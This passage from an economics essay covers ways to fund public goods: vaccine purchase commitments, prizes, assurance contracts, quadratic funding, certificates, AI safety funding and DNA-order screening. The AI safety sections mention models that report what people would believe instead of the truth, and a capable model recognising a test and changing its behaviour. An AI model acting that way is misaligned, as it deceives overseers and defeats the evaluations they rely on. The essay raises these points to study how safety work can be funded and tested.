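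A later evaluation published by Gavi drew on interviews with 71 experts and compared the rollout with those of three other vaccines. It concluded that the commitment had increased supply and probably coverage, although demand might have been high anyway. Supply fell well short of demand in the first three or four years. Gavi's demand forecasts were consistently too optimistic, which made manufacturers less confident in them. This was a serious weakness because manufacturers carried most of the risk of low demand.

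### Too late and too expensive?

The strongest critic, the MSF Access Campaign (2020), which is the part of Médecins Sans Frontières that campaigns for cheaper medicines, objected that Pfizer and GSK were about to bring their vaccines to market when the scheme began, and that they received most of the subsidy. By June 2020, contracts had allotted the two companies $1,237.5 million, or 82.5% of the fund. The only newcomer, the Serum Institute of India, had 5%.

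Kremer and colleagues agree that the vaccines were in late-stage trials, but argue that the main task by then was to get companies to build enough capacity. That is reasonable. However, the scheme's first listed objective was to speed up the development of vaccines suited to poor countries, and the later evaluation found no evidence that the commitment had sped up research on new ones. It did find that the scheme had encouraged the use of multi-dose vials, which lowered costs and helped to expand supply.

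The MSF Access Campaign also considered the price too high. In the summary of its critique, it argues that a lower cap might still have attracted manufacturers if they had disclosed more about their costs and if more people with economic or industry experience had been involved. It adds that prices fell by only about 15% in a decade and that countries may struggle to pay once they lose Gavi's support. The Serum Institute's contract, at $2 a dose, shows that a much lower price was possible by 2020. It is weaker evidence of what was possible in 2009, and the institute had also received substantial push funding.

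Kremer and colleagues reply that the relevant figure is the lowest price a company would accept, which can be well above its production cost. A company may refuse a low price, for example, because it fears that richer countries will demand the same one. Gavi was paying $2.90 a dose at the time, while lower-income countries in the Americas paid $12 or more and the US government paid $137.

They also argue that offering too little is much worse than offering too much. By their estimate, each dose saves 0.063 years of healthy life. Offering $2 instead of $3.50 saves $1.50 a dose, enough to buy about 0.0009 healthy years in a programme that costs $1,638 per healthy year. If the companies refuse the lower offer, the loss is about 0.061 healthy years per dose, even after the donors spend the money elsewhere. The lower offer is therefore better only if the chance of refusal is below 1.5% (0.0009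 / 0.061).

| Cost of a healthy year in the best alternative programme | Chance of refusal below which $2 is the better offer |
|---|---|
| $1,638 | 1.5% |
| $500 | 5.4% |
| $150 | 25.4% |

The reply is convincing for a donor with no better use for the money than the one in the first row. It is much weaker in the last row, where the donor could accept a one-in-four risk of refusal. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less, since both kept supplying at about $3 and one probably had much higher costs than the other. The campaign's request for cost data fits their argument, because a donor who knows more about costs can offer less without much risk of refusal.

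The same reasoning applies to the 20 cents a dose that countries had to pay. Even against the $150 alternative, abolishing this payment would have been worthwhile if it had increased the number of children vaccinated by 5%. India alone could have increased the number by about half.

### Close and distant targets

The pneumococcal vaccine was what economists call a technologically close target. A vaccine for the strains common in rich countries was already on sale, so the standard could require new vaccines to produce an immune response no worse than that of a licensed one. The donors could also read published trial results, but they did not know how much the doses cost to make.

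Kremer and Rachel Glennerster had first proposed such commitments in 2004 for distant targets, such as a malaria vaccine. When the target is distant, donors know little about which approach will work or what the product will be like. They have to write the standard years ahead, and may have no existing product to compare with. Specifying too much may exclude the best solution, while specifying too little may oblige them to pay for a product that meets every condition but that nobody wants.

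One way to protect donors is to make users pay a small part of the price. If no country will pay 20 cents for a dose, the donors keep their money, even if the contract did not foresee what would be wrong with the product. The need for a vaccine can also disappear. Kremer and colleagues give the example of an excellent malaria vaccine that arrives after genetic engineers have wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease.

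The best way to divide the money also depends on how close a vaccine is to being developed. UNICEF held back part of the pneumococcal fund in each round to attract new manufacturers and encourage competition. When a vaccine is still a distant target, reserving money for later entrants weakens the incentive to be first, and competition can't begin until a first vaccine exists. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) uses a formal model to show that the best design depends heavily on how far development has gone.

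Distant targets may bring larger benefits, since a commitment to a nearly finished product mostly pays for something that already has a high p0. But political incentives favour close targets. Companies with a product almost ready have good reason to lobby, including over the wording of the standard, and a politician who backs a distant target may be out of office before it succeeds. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments together, some of which would produce results quickly.

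### Prizes and carbon removal

A prize is also pull funding, but it usually pays one lump sum for meeting a criterion, whether or not anybody uses the result. The pneumococcal fund paid for each dose that UNICEF bought, which tied a company's revenue to adoption. Prizes work better for discoveries that anyone can copy once published, such as mathematical proofs.

In either form, the builder bears the risk of failure. If a project costs $10 million and has a 30% chance of success, the reward has to be at least $33 million for the builder to break even on average. If several teams compete for one prize, each has a smaller chance of winning, so the prize has to be larger. The funder doesn't have to choose a team in advance, but a small research group may be unable to raise $10 million for a project with a 30% chance of success. Kremer and colleagues therefore see pull funding as an addition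 to grants, not a replacement.

Gavi's later scheme for vaccine production in Africa pays manufacturers sooner than the pneumococcal commitment did. Under Gavi's published terms, a manufacturer can earn $10 million to $25 million for reaching a milestone, plus 30 to 50 cents a dose. It can therefore recover part of its investment before it has sold many doses.

Frontier is an advance market commitment for a much more distant target. The payments company Stripe launched it with other firms in April 2022 to buy an initial $925 million of permanent carbon removal by 2030. Susan Athey, Rachel Glennerster, Christopher Snyder and Nan Ransohoff had proposed the idea in Politico a few months earlier. Ransohoff, who leads Frontier, told The Atlantic that the market will probably need to reach $1 trillion a year, which is more than a thousand times Frontier's initial fund.

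Frontier's success depends on later buyers, probably governments, who have not promised to buy anything. The pneumococcal suppliers at least knew that Gavi intended to keep buying at the lower price. Carbon removal also lacks the protection that co-payments provide, because buried carbon has no users who would notice if it leaked, so the buyer has to rely entirely on measurement.

### Prizes for AI safety

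Two prizes from 2022 show how hard it is to specify a result in AI safety. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, offered up to $50,000 for ideas on how to train a model to report what it knows, even when people cannot check the answer. It called this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. For instance, a model that guards a diamond might know that a thief has replaced the diamond with a photograph, while the people watching through the camera see nothing wrong.

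Entrants proposed training methods, and the center's researchers looked for counterexamples in which a method could produce a model that reports what people would believe instead of the truth. According to its *ELK Prize Results* (2022), the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 of them $5,000 to $20,000 each. Including honourable mentions, it paid out $274,000. No entry solved the problem. The contest bought many ideas cheaply, but the center was rewarding promising steps because there was no finished method to buy.

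The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize sought something easier to measure, tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Such tasks might reveal failures that get worse as models grow. The organisers offered up to $250,000 but awarded only 11 third prizes of $5,000 each and kept the rest, because no entry met their standard for a first or second prize. A grant programme would have spent the money before the results could be judged.

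The winning tasks soon became less significant. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Jason Wei and colleagues tested the 11 tasks on larger models, and performance still fell steadily with size on only four. On six, it fell at first and then recovered. The entrants had met the criterion honestly with the models available at the time. A ten-year purchase commitment, like the vaccine contracts, would have had to keep paying for results that the next generation of models had made obsolete.

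### When the test can be gamed

A larger reward normally attracts more effort, but if a developer can pass the test without making anything safer, it also attracts more cheating. Suppose a real safety method costs $15 million to develop and has a 50% chance of working and passing the test. With an honest test, a prize of $30 million is enough to make the attempt break even. Now suppose a company can instead spend $1 million on tuning a model to the test, and that this passes with probability g. With a prize of P million dollars, real work is the better choice only if

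0.5P − 15 > gP − 1, that is, P > 14 / (0.5 − g)

If tuning passes the test 10% of the time, the prize has to exceed $35 million, and at 40% it has to exceed $140 million. If tuning passes half the time or more, no prize is large enough, because every extra dollar rewards cheating at least as much as real work. The funder should then pay for a better test before offering a bigger prize.

Knowing how a vaccine trial works gives a manufacturer little help in gaming it, because a child's immune response does not depend on that knowledge. AI developers, by contrast, can train a model on the kinds of question a test contains, and a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Even if every competitor is honest, a prize for the best score on a safety benchmark that tracks general capability could go to whoever trains the biggest model rather than the safest one.

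One remedy is to let expert judges decide, as the Alignment Research Center did. Judges can reject an entry that passes on a technicality, but the more discretion they have, the less a company can count on being paid, which brings back the hold-up problem. Researchers may accept that risk for a $20,000 prize and a few weeks' work, but a company that has to invest $15 million probably won't. It might if the judges were as independent of the funder as Gavi's committee was and had to follow published rules. Publishing the standard but keeping the test questions secret would give companies more certainty, as long as nobody leaks the questions.

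The funder can also spread out the payments. Gavi could suspend payments for a vaccine if a regulator withdrew its licence or the World Health Organization withdrew its approval. A commitment to buy an AI safety tool could pay a fixed sum for each year in which outside teams try to defeat the tool and fail. In the example, a cheat passes the first test 40% of the time. If it passed each later test independently at the same rate, it would pass three in a row about 6% of the time. But if the outside teams all overlook the same weakness, the later tests add little.

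## Assurance contracts and quadratic funding

The vaccine donors were willing to pay, but it was hard to get companies to trust them. The five developers who could all use the same testing tool have a different problem. The tool costs 10 and is worth 4 to each, so each would like the others to pay. Economists have designed contracts and matching schemes intended to make paying the sensible choice for every member of such a group.

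### A contract that all five must sign

In an assurance contract, an organiser collects pledges only if they reach a threshold. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way. Suppose an organiser offers to build the testing tool if all five developers sign and pay 3 each. A developer that refuses can no longer use the tool at the others' expense, because its refusal cancels the project. If the other four sign, a developer gains 4 − 3 = 1 by signing and nothing by refusing.

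But a developer that expects another to refuse gains nothing by signing, and loses a little if it has to pay a lawyer to read the contract. All five may therefore refuse. In that case the tool still doesn't get built, but with the threshold the cause is a coordination failure rather than free-riding.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, added a bonus. If too few people sign, the organiser pays something to everyone who did. With a bonus of 0.5, a developer faces these payoffs:

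| | The other four all sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Signing is now each developer's best choice whatever the others do, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. All five sign, so the organiser pays no bonus. It collects 15, spends 10 on the tool and keeps 5.

An organiser who knew exactly what the tool was worth could charge just under 4 and keep almost 10. Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to push the price down towards 2, where the five payments just cover the cost.

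### One signature fewer

Now suppose that four signatures are enough. Four payments of 3 bring in 12, which still covers the cost.

| How many of the other four sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 1 | 4 |
| Three | 1 | 0 |
| Two or fewer | 0.5 | 0 |

A developer that expects the other four to sign does best to refuse, so free-riding returns. Tabarrok shows that if each developer settles on a definite choice, exactly four sign and the fifth benefits for free. All five still get the tool, and the organiser keeps 2. But every developer would rather be the fifth, and the contract doesn't determine which one it is. If each instead signs with a probability of 67%, at which signing and refusing have the same expected payoff, they get the tool only 46% of the time.

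Readers raised this objection to *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong that campaigned for such contracts. The post's example was a road that a builder would pave only if all ten villagers signed. Commenters replied that the unanimity rule already stops free-riding there, and that the bonus only removes the fear that others will not sign. Most real campaigns set a target in money and do not name the people who must pay, so anyone who expects a campaign to succeed can leave it to others. One commenter thought this was acceptable because the aim is to fund the project, not to make everyone contribute. That seems right, but it means the bonus mostly encourages people who would otherwise hold back because they expect the campaign to fail.

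Organisers have reasons to avoid requiring unanimity. If each developer is 95% likely to sign, all five sign 77% of the time, but a hundred would all sign less than 1% of the time. Requiring unanimity also depends on a threat to abandon the tool if anyone refuses, which nobody wants to carry out. If four developers have signed and one has refused, the organiser can earn 2 by building the tool anyway or lose 2 in bonuses by declaring failure. The four signers would also rather have the tool, because each gains 1 from it and only 0.5 from the bonus. A developer that foresees this will treat a threshold of five as a threshold of four.

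### Larger groups

So far, the organiser has known what the tool is worth to each person. Tabarrok also considers a group whose members know only their own values. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the organiser does best by requiring about half the group to sign, and the contract succeeds about half the time.

Under Tabarrok's formula, the most an organiser can expect to collect, after bonuses, is the good's value to the least keen signer, multiplied by the number of signatures required and by the chance that exactly that number sign. That is the only case in which every signature is decisive, so nobody can free-ride. For 100 people who value a good at 50 in total, the organiser can collect only about 2, or 4% of the value. For 10,000 people who value it at 5,000 in total, the figure is about 20, or 0.4%. Profit therefore grows with the square root of the group's size, not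 in proportion to it as Tabarrok wrote.

Another LessWrong post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, is similarly pessimistic, arguing that these contracts are unlikely to raise much money unless the organiser can identify many people who value the good above some minimum. Identifying such contributors is easier among five AI developers than among the general public.

### Bonuses in the laboratory

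Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, put students at Purdue University into groups of ten and offered them projects that each needed 300 experimental dollars. Each student privately learned how much a project was worth to her, between 20 and 100, so a group's combined value for a project averaged 600. The group had two minutes to pledge, and everyone could see the running total. Students could pledge as often as they liked but could not withdraw a pledge. They were paid in real money, about $26 each on average.

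Some projects offered no bonus. Others promised to give students their money back plus 20% of what they had pledged if the project missed its target. A third group paid the 20% only on pledges made in the first minute.

| | No bonus | Bonus on all pledges | Bonus on early pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that reached the target | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall of the others | 86 | 29 | 50 |
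| Average bonus cost per project | – | 21 | 13 |
| Organiser's average return if a project costs 250 to carry out | 25 | 17 | 32 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate by more than chance would explain, but the difference between their success rates could be due to chance. The early bonus was clearly cheaper. When the bonus covered all pledges, many students waited until the last few seconds to pledge, and some projects failed because the final pledges fell short of the target. The bonus on all pledges cost the organiser more than the extra successes brought in. The early bonus paid for itself even when the organiser's margin was only about 10%.

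In an earlier experiment, Cason and Zubrickas also found that bonuses helped when people could choose among several projects. But even the best rule left a third of worthwhile projects without funding. According to Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a summary of a talk by Tabarrok, organisers pay the bonus about 33% of the time, although in theory they never should, so anyone who offers one needs money set aside.

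Every project in that experiment was worth more than it cost, so the students never had to spot a bad one. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, tested whether a bonus also helps investors spot bad projects. Each project needed a dollar from each of two investors. A good project paid each of them $3, a bad one lost their money, and a dollar not invested earned a safe $1.50. Entrepreneurs knew whether their project was good, while investors at best received an occasional warning about a bad one.

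When entrepreneurs could choose whether to offer a bonus, they offered it for 70% of good projects and 31% of bad ones. Investors funded 45.9% of the good projects, compared with 17.5% when the experimenters assigned bonuses at random. The rate for bad projects was about 13% either way. A bonus can therefore be evidence of quality, because an entrepreneur with a poor project is more likely to have to pay it. The evidence is weaker for a public good, because the organiser of a testing tool pays the bonus if the campaign raises too little money, but not if the finished tool is useless.

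### Bonuses outside the laboratory

Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), an essay by Tabarrok, suggests that private organisers could use such contracts to supply bridges, harbours and canals. The attempts so far have been far smaller. The LessWrong post lists four that its author knew of:

- A campaign for the Center for Election Science succeeded, with $300 from 20 people.
- A writer who wanted $250 to review a book got pledges of $225.
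- The same writer asked for $700 to hold dinners at a house in Berkeley and failed.
- A campaign for a dark colour scheme on a prediction-market site missed its target, which was in play money, but the site introduced the scheme anyway.

The last case is a small example of the threat that nobody wants to carry out. People who pledged would have been just as well off keeping their play money.

The author then used a contract of this kind to ask for $629, a month's pay for building a website where others could offer such contracts. The campaign raised nearly three times that amount after Tabarrok mentioned it on his blog, and the site opened in November 2023. People kept giving after the campaign reached its target, even though they could then have had the website for free. Goodwill and publicity probably explain this better than the bonus does.

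According to the post, the idea sees little use because few people who produce public goods have heard of it. Commenters on the post suspected that the law was the obstacle. A promise to return more money than someone paid in looks a little like a lottery or a security, and none of them was sure how a regulator would treat it. Bonuses may also attract people who pledge because they expect the campaign to fail. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (August 2026) still relied on laboratory experiments as evidence that bonuses work.

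### Matching by square roots

Quadratic funding does not need a threshold, but it does need someone with a pool of money. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl set out the method in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019). The pool tops up a project's contributions until the project has the square of the sum of their square roots:

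funding = (√c1 + √c2 + … + √cn)²

The square roots of one hundred $1 gifts add up to 100, so the project receives 100 squared, or $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool. A single $100 gift has a square root of 10, so the project receives $100 and the pool adds nothing. The formula favours projects that many people support, because free-riding does most damage to them.

Under ideal conditions, the result meets Samuelson's condition that everyone's marginal benefits add up to the marginal cost. F denotes the project's total funding, and c denotes one person's gift.

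1. If she gives slightly more, F grows by √F / √c for each extra dollar.
2. Let v be her own benefit from one more dollar of funding. She keeps giving until v × √F / √c = 1, which means that v = √c / √F.
3. Add this up over all contributors. The square roots of the gifts sum to √F, so the benefits sum to √F / √F = 1.

An extra dollar of funding is then worth exactly one dollar to the contributors as a group.

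In the modular version of the testing tool, each module costs 10, and successive modules are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to each developer, so the group should build three. If each developer gives 1.2, the formula turns the total of 6 into 30, enough for three modules. An extra dollar from one developer would then add 5 dollars of funding. Those 5 dollars are worth 5 × 0.2 = 1 to that developer when spent on the third module, which just justifies giving the dollar, but only 0.5 when spent on the fourth, so the developer gives no more. The developers therefore build the right number of modules, with four-fifths of the money coming from the pool.

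### What a limited pool does

The proof assumes that the pool can pay whatever the formula requires. Real pools have a fixed size, and the usual solution is to scale down every match by the same proportion. Suppose project A has 100 gifts of $1 and project B has four gifts of $25. The formula gives matches of $9,900 and $300, but the pool holds only $1,020, a tenth of the total, so A gets a match of $990 and B gets $30.

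A donor's incentive to give shrinks by much more than nine-tenths. With an unlimited pool, if one of A's donors gave slightly more, A's funding would rise by $100 for each extra dollar. With the fixed pool, A already has 97% of the money, and its match would rise by only about 29 cents for each extra dollar. If A were the only project, its donors could not increase the match at all. The formula still favours projects with broad support, but it no longer brings total funding to the right level.

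Fake identities are a more obvious weakness. Someone who splits $100 among 100 accounts can turn it into $10,000 for her own project if the matching pool is large enough. Checking identities prevents this but not collusion between real people. If ten friends each give $100 to a project that one of them owns, the project receives $10,000, and they can share a profit of $9,000.

The match is a sum over pairs of donors. Each pair adds twice the square root of the product of their gifts, so 100 gifts of $1 form 4,950 pairs that add $2 each. One defence, proposed by Buterin, makes collusion less profitable by reducing the amount a pair adds when the same two people keep supporting the same projects. This also penalises honest donors who happen to agree.

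### Gitcoin's rounds

Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for open-source software, mostly around Ethereum, began running quadratic rounds in 2019. According to Buterin's review of the ninth round, in early 2021, about 12,000 people gave $1.38 million to 812 projects, and the matching pool was $500,000. The pool added 36 cents per dollar given, whereas the formula with no limit on matching money would add $99 per dollar to a project with 100 equal gifts. Gitcoin's rounds are good evidence that thousands of small donors will help decide how to divide a matching pool, but they hardly test whether the method leads to the right amount of spending.

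The match also favored popular recipients. In the fourth round, in early 2020, an Ethereum supporter's Twitter account was among the leading recipients in the media category, and people argued over whether its posts were a public good. Some projects later gave their donors valuable tokens, which gave people another reason to open extra accounts. Gitcoin responded with identity checks and later reduced the match for groups of donors who gave in similar patterns. Funders of AI safety should expect the same problems, and perhaps worse ones, since most small donors cannot tell whether a testing method is good or just well advertised.

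### Paying after the fact

Retroactive funding tries to avoid such guesses by paying for work once its value is clear. A prize does this too, but its funder has to write the criterion in advance. An impact certificate adds investors, who pay a team early for a claim to the credit for its work. A philanthropist buys the certificate from them later if the work turned out well.

The LessWrong post on assurance contracts objects that only an altruist has a reason to buy the certificate, because the work is already done and everyone can use the result while the investor goes bankrupt. Unless a buyer has made a firm promise, the public goods problem only moves from before the work to after it.

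The trials have depended on such buyers. In 2015 Paul Christiano and Katja Grace offered to buy certificates for finished work and made a few small purchases, but no lasting market followed. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, has spent far more. In its third retroactive round, which ended in January 2024, about 500 projects shared 30 million of Optimism's own tokens, then worth roughly $100 million. Voters in a retroactive round don't have to predict success, but they still have to measure it, and in this round fewer than 150 voters had to judge more than 600 applications. Optimism switched to narrower rounds afterwards.

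Certificates also have a flaw that matters for dangerous technology: their price cannot fall below zero. Suppose a project is equally likely to do $10 million of good or $20 million of harm. On average it does $5 million of harm, but its certificate will be worth either $10 million or nothing, so an investor would pay up to $5 million for it. A philanthropist can avoid rewarding such gambles by refusing to buy certificates for projects that looked harmful when they started, even if they ended well.

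### Moral public goods

The five developers would all use the tool they pay for, but many donors to AI safety give mainly to benefit other people. These donors can free-ride on each other too. Suppose each of 1,000 rich people values a dollar spent on preventing an AI disaster as much as one cent spent on herself. None of them gives anything, because each would give up a dollar for something she values at one cent. But if all of them gave a dollar, each would lose $1 and the cause would get $1,000, which she values at $10. So all 1,000 would vote for a tax that made everyone give, even though none of them would give voluntarily.

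Christiano called this a moral public good. Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could change society, traces the idea to Milton Friedman in *Moral public goods are a big deal*. The paper lists reducing existential risk and relieving poverty as examples. It also answers the common taunt that people who favour higher taxes for a good cause should simply donate. Someone can, without contradiction, refuse to donate alone but support a tax that makes everyone contribute.

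Forethought at first expected that voluntary contracts might solve the problem once advanced AI made deals cheap to write and enforce, but later found free-riding surprisingly hard to avoid. The good has no users an organiser could exclude, and it is hard to tell whether someone who claims not to care about the cause is telling the truth. An assurance contract among the 1,000 would have to take effect without everyone signing, so people could still free-ride. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping a government that can tax.

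The argument depends on people giving more when the return is higher. In the example, each person gives nothing at a low return and would give everything at a high one. Forethought concedes that people today behave more as if they set aside a fixed share of their income for good causes, whatever the return. If so, a matching scheme would change which causes they support but not how much they give.

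### When the buyers are a few companies

Dominant assurance contracts should suit frontier developers better than the public because there are only a handful of developers. An organiser can name everyone who has to sign, estimate what a tool is worth to each and afford the lawyers. The main difficulty is that the developers compete. If the testing tool would be worth 4 to a developer but a rival's use of it would cost that developer 2 in lost business, the tool's net value to the developer is only 2, and it will refuse to pay 3. If the contract requires all five developers to sign, that refusal leaves them all without the tool.

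*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the unanimity rule to the AI race. Under the clause, a company that makes extremely large profits from AI gives a fixed share of them to good causes, but only if all its competitors have also signed. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this makes losing less bad, so companies take more care.

Suppose two companies in a race know nothing about their relative capabilities, and each regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster. The risk of disaster is 50%. If both promise to give two-thirds of the prize to causes that each company values half as much as keeping the money, both choose complete safety, the risk falls to zero, and each company's expected payoff doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. Bova and colleagues find that signing is most attractive when the race is most dangerous. They also admit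 that the winner may become powerful enough to break its promise, and a bonus for signing would not prevent that.

Two proposals would use insurance, which a government can make compulsory. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) suggests that the government insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers. Anyone who trains a model using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. To set the fees, the government would survey experts, including the developers, and pay more for answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. Under certain assumptions, respondents earn the most by answering honestly.

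Fees would then pay for safety research through quadratic funding. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add matching funds. If five developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $25 million. Developers would have a reason to choose projects that work, because research that lowers the risk would also lower their fees. Quadratic funding by itself counts only the benefits to contributors, so the fees are meant to make developers benefit from reducing the public's risk. If the survey underestimates a danger, developers will support too little research on it.

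With so few contributors, officials can easily stop a developer from posing as several companies, but they would find collusion much harder to stop. For example, the five developers could each move $1 million of research they had planned anyway into a joint project and collect $20 million in matching money. Trout recognises that the method needs defences against collusion and fraud, and says it needs more testing.

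The government would also have to keep any fees it did not spend. If it returned them to the developers in equal shares, each dollar of match would cost every developer 20 cents. An extra dollar from one developer would still add $5 of funding, but it would cost that developer $1.80, including $0.80 for its share of the match. The first module of the testing tool would return $2 and the second only $1.50, so the developers would stop after one module instead of three.

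In his later article on insurance, Trout prefers a private insurer that specialises in catastrophic AI risks, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. He doubts that one would form unless the law required the major developers to buy cover. The law would also bar a developer from setting up its own insurer. Insurers in other industries sometimes pay for safety research because it reduces claims, and a mutual for AI could serve as a joint research fund. If it covered the losses of all five developers, the testing tool would be worth 20 to it and cost 10, so it would build the tool without quadratic funding or bonuses. The law would prevent free-riding by making every developer a member.

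Like a single developer, a mutual could not pay out more than it owns, so it would still undervalue preventing the largest disasters. Its members would also have less reason to be careful once they were insured, unless the mutual inspected them and charged the riskier ones more. To fund research on the worst outcomes, it would need a government subsidy or a legal duty to spend part of its premiums on that research.

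## Screening of DNA orders

Scientists who need a particular stretch of DNA usually order it from a company that makes custom DNA. The same service could help someone build a dangerous virus or toxin. Scientists demonstrated the risk in 2002 by making poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The materials cost $300,000 then and would cost less than $1,000 today, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026).

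Suppliers can reduce the risk by screening, which means checking the order and the customer before shipping. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how companies like his do this. The supplier compares the order with DNA from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

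Screening looks like a weakest-link good, because a customer refused by one supplier can order from another that does not screen. It also puts companies that screen at a disadvantage. Gammack points out that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means giving up a sale, while a supplier that skips it may win the order.

Suppose screening costs a supplier $50,000 a year, and the supplier loses another $100,000 in profit because honest but impatient customers go to faster rivals. If a law makes every rival screen too, the supplier still pays the $50,000 but keeps most of the $100,000. Companies that already screen can therefore gain from a law that requires it, and many have asked for one.

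### Forty companies and 80% of the market

Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In 2009, suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to follow a common screening protocol. According to IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, members make up roughly 80% of the industry. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) similarly estimated that about one order in five goes unscreened.

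These figures overstate coverage. The consortium has 40 members from ten countries (Diggans, 2025, *Protecting DNA Data Storage*). About 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA, so at most a fifth of them are members. Someone who wants to avoid the checks needs only one supplier willing to sell without them, however small, so the share of companies that screen matters more for safety than their share of sales.

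Some companies outside the consortium also screen orders. But nobody enforces the protocol, even among members, and Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Critics disputed its methods, but IFP reports that several unpublished studies reached the same broad conclusion.

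### Free tools

Nonprofits tried to raise coverage by giving screening software away. SecureDNA is a free, automated system that checks orders against a regularly updated database without exposing what honest customers are buying. The Common Mechanism is open-source software that a supplier can run on its own computers. It identifies sequences of concern, finds the closest match among regulated pathogens and clears harmless genes, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NTI developed it with the World Economic Forum, and it now belongs to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss foundation launched in 2024.

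Philanthropy pays for most of this, and the published sums are small. IBBIS's funding appeal, *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU*, lists two grants from Sentinel Bio as the foundation's main recent income. Sentinel Bio is a nonprofit that funds biosecurity and is unrelated to B612's Sentinel telescope. Its July 2025 grant was $36,000 plus up to $175,000 to match industry contributions. The amount of its May 2026 grant is not public. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate, has provided core funding.

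Sentinel Bio's two grants mostly fund policy work and a consortium, SBRC, that defines which sequences are dangerous. Very little of the money goes to the software. For 2027, SBRC asked for $539,800 to have technical standards ready by mid-year, or $305,500 to have them ready late in the year (SBRC, 2026).

IBBIS has users in the United States, the EU, China and Latin America but does not publish how many. It does publish percentages for a group that ranges from companies considering the tool to companies using it. The smallest group that fits those percentages is 28 organisations at the start of one quarter of 2026 and 34 at the end. If 34 is the real total, the tool reaches only 17% of the world's 200 or so gene-length suppliers, even counting all 34 as suppliers that use it. The number of users rose by 25% that quarter, partly because, as IBBIS notes, there were few to begin with.

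### Why free software was not enough

A DNA supplier gains little for itself by installing a screening tool, whereas a website that installed a certificate from Let's Encrypt got encryption at once. IFP notes that nobody is known to have made a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so suppliers think the risk is low. If somebody did, investigators would have trouble tracing the DNA to its maker unless suppliers kept good records, so a careless supplier can expect to avoid blame as well as harm.

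Free software also removes only the smaller part of the cost. Comparing sequences is fast and automatic, but checking customers means looking at their publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which these checks cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. A supplier with 1,000 new customers a year would save nearly $13,000 by using AI assistance. But even the higher bill, about $14,000, is modest for a company of that size, which suggests that the lack of commercial benefit matters more than the cost. In *SafelyBio customer screening for DNA synthesis providers*, Palmer and Bream name adoption as the main risk for their start-up, which sells customer checks, because suppliers see such checks as a cost without commercial upside.

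Persuading suppliers to adopt screening tools is slow. IBBIS reports that a supplier takes a median of seven months from first contact to adopt its tool, and that every organisation whose progress it highlighted that quarter had met its staff in person. When IBBIS wrote its funding appeal, fewer than ten people in the world worked full-time on this kind of outreach. It had four people working on the software, which was not the bottleneck, and none working full-time on adoption, so it asked for $190,000 to $265,000, mostly to hire someone.

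Customer demand can work faster. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had lacked a commercial reason to use a premium screening tool. It started using one because its customers could qualify for American research grants only if they bought from a company that screens.

### Does every supplier have to screen?

IFP's essay argues that calling screening a weakest-link good is misleading. Screening can stop an attacker by blocking the order, prompting an investigation, or deterring the attempt. Deterrence depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Thefts fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it.

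The comparison with LoJack makes partial screening look more effective than it is. A thief who steals 100 cars, each with a 2% chance of carrying a transmitter, has an 87% chance of taking at least one that does, but somebody who needs a single order of DNA doesn't face that accumulating risk. In IFP's own model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly only above 50–60%. IFP proposes a target of more than 80% coverage by 2030, with 90% of suppliers able to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

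A rough calculation shows how much investigating refused orders can reduce the risk. If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those recognise a dangerous order, a supplier chosen at random will stop it 72% of the time. If the supplier merely refuses, the customer can try elsewhere, and at least one of three attempts will succeed 63% of the time. If the first refusal leads to an investigation that ends the plot, the customer's chance of success is only 28%. A funder should therefore value reporting and record-keeping about as highly as better detection.

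The 80% figure is a reasonable target, not an established threshold. Sentinel Bio paid for the modelling and its staff wrote the essay, and nobody has data on how would-be attackers react to screening. If the model is roughly right, persuading one more supplier to screen is worth little while coverage is low, and much more once a law has made most of the others do so.

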